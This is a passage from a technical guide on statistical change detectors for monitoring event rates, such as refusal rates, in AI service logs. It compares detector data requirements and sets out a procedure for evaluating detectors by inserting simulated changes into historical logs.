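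Other differences make AI logs harder to monitor. Apart from trends and seasons, the simulated counts were independent from week to week, so the tests didn't include anything like a script that retries for six hours. The detectors also had years of history from an unchanged reporting system, which an AI operator may not have.

### What each detector needs

An operator can rule out some detectors by checking what data is available. The table summarises each detector's data requirements, using the invented service's target for figures that depend on a target.

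| Detector | Data needed | Assumptions | What the false alarm guarantee covers | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson limit or CUSUM | Counts and exposure, with at least 200 past hours | Independent events and a known baseline | Average run length, if the model is exact | Retries, an unmodelled cycle, a baseline set too low |
| Negative binomial with regression | Counts, exposure, time and user segment, with at least four weeks of history | Past cycles continue, and the extra variation follows the model | Approximate chance of a false alarm in each hour | Correlated hours, new user groups, a poor estimate of dispersion |
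| Rank-based limit | At least 719 normal hours | Exchangeable counts or residuals | Chance of a false alarm in each hour, averaged over possible histories | A leftover daily cycle, drift, a new release |
| Conformal martingale | Past hours to rank against | Exchangeability of the whole series | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Any predictable pattern, overlapping totals, long bursts |
| E-detector | An upper limit for the normal rate, from history or policy | The conditional mean stays below the limit | Minimum average run length, counted in updates | Retries, a limit set too low |
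| Canary test | Simultaneous traffic on two versions, with no history | Random assignment and independent events | Chance of ever raising a false alarm during the test | Retries, different user mixes |

### Replaying old logs with inserted changes

The outbreak studies used no AI logs, so an operator who has several suitable detectors should compare them on the service's own history. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, provide a good model. They added 310 simulated outbreaks to real daily counts from the Seattle area and compared six detectors, each set to raise alerts at a rate of 1%. For event rates in an AI system, the procedure could be:

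1. Collect several months of logs and relabel them with one version of the labeller. Remove known incidents and keep them for step 6.
2. Divide the logs by date into three periods, one to fit baselines, one to set thresholds and one for testing.
3. Run every detector on the second period without any threshold and record its score each hour. Then choose thresholds that give all detectors the same average run length.
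4. Insert changes into the third period at random times, including nights and weekends. Use lasting rises, one-hour spikes and slow drifts of several sizes.
5. Run the detectors with their thresholds fixed. Record the share of changes that each detects within a set time, such as 24 hours, and the median delay. Count an alarm before the change as a false alarm.
6. Run the detectors on the real incidents from step 1.

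Step 3 needs a lot of data. At one false alarm per 720 hours, a month of logs contains about one false alarm, too few to compare detectors. Measuring the rate to within about 30% takes around ten false alarms, or ten months of logs from one stream. An operator with many similar streams can pool them. Otherwise, the operator can use the block bootstrap to produce longer artificial series, within the limits described earlier. The *focus* package by Romano and colleagues can run a detector over a whole series without a threshold and return every score, so the operator can try many thresholds after a single run.

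The way the operator inserts a change in step 4 also affects how easy it looks to detect. To raise the refusal rate from 1% to 1.3%, the simplest method is to relabel a random 0.303% of the answered requests as refusals. The added refusals are independent, so this makes detection look too easy if real refusals come in bursts. A more realistic method is to copy refused tasks, with all their retries, from the same hour of another week until the refusal count has risen by 30%.

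In step 5, missed changes need to be reported separately, as a detection rate next to the delay, so that they don't distort the measure of speed. Noufaily and colleagues gave every undetected outbreak the worst possible score for speed, so a method that missed many outbreaks also looked slow. If missed changes are left out instead, a detector that finds only the largest changes will look fast.

A detection rate of 80% measured on 300 inserted changes would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points if the changes were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the changes share the same few weeks of background traffic. A difference of two or three points between detectors therefore does not justify choosing the more complicated one.

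The operator can test a canary comparison on old logs too, by randomly splitting past users into two groups and inserting the change into only one. Repeating the random split many times without inserting a change shows how often retries cause false alarms, since the two groups should then differ only by chance.
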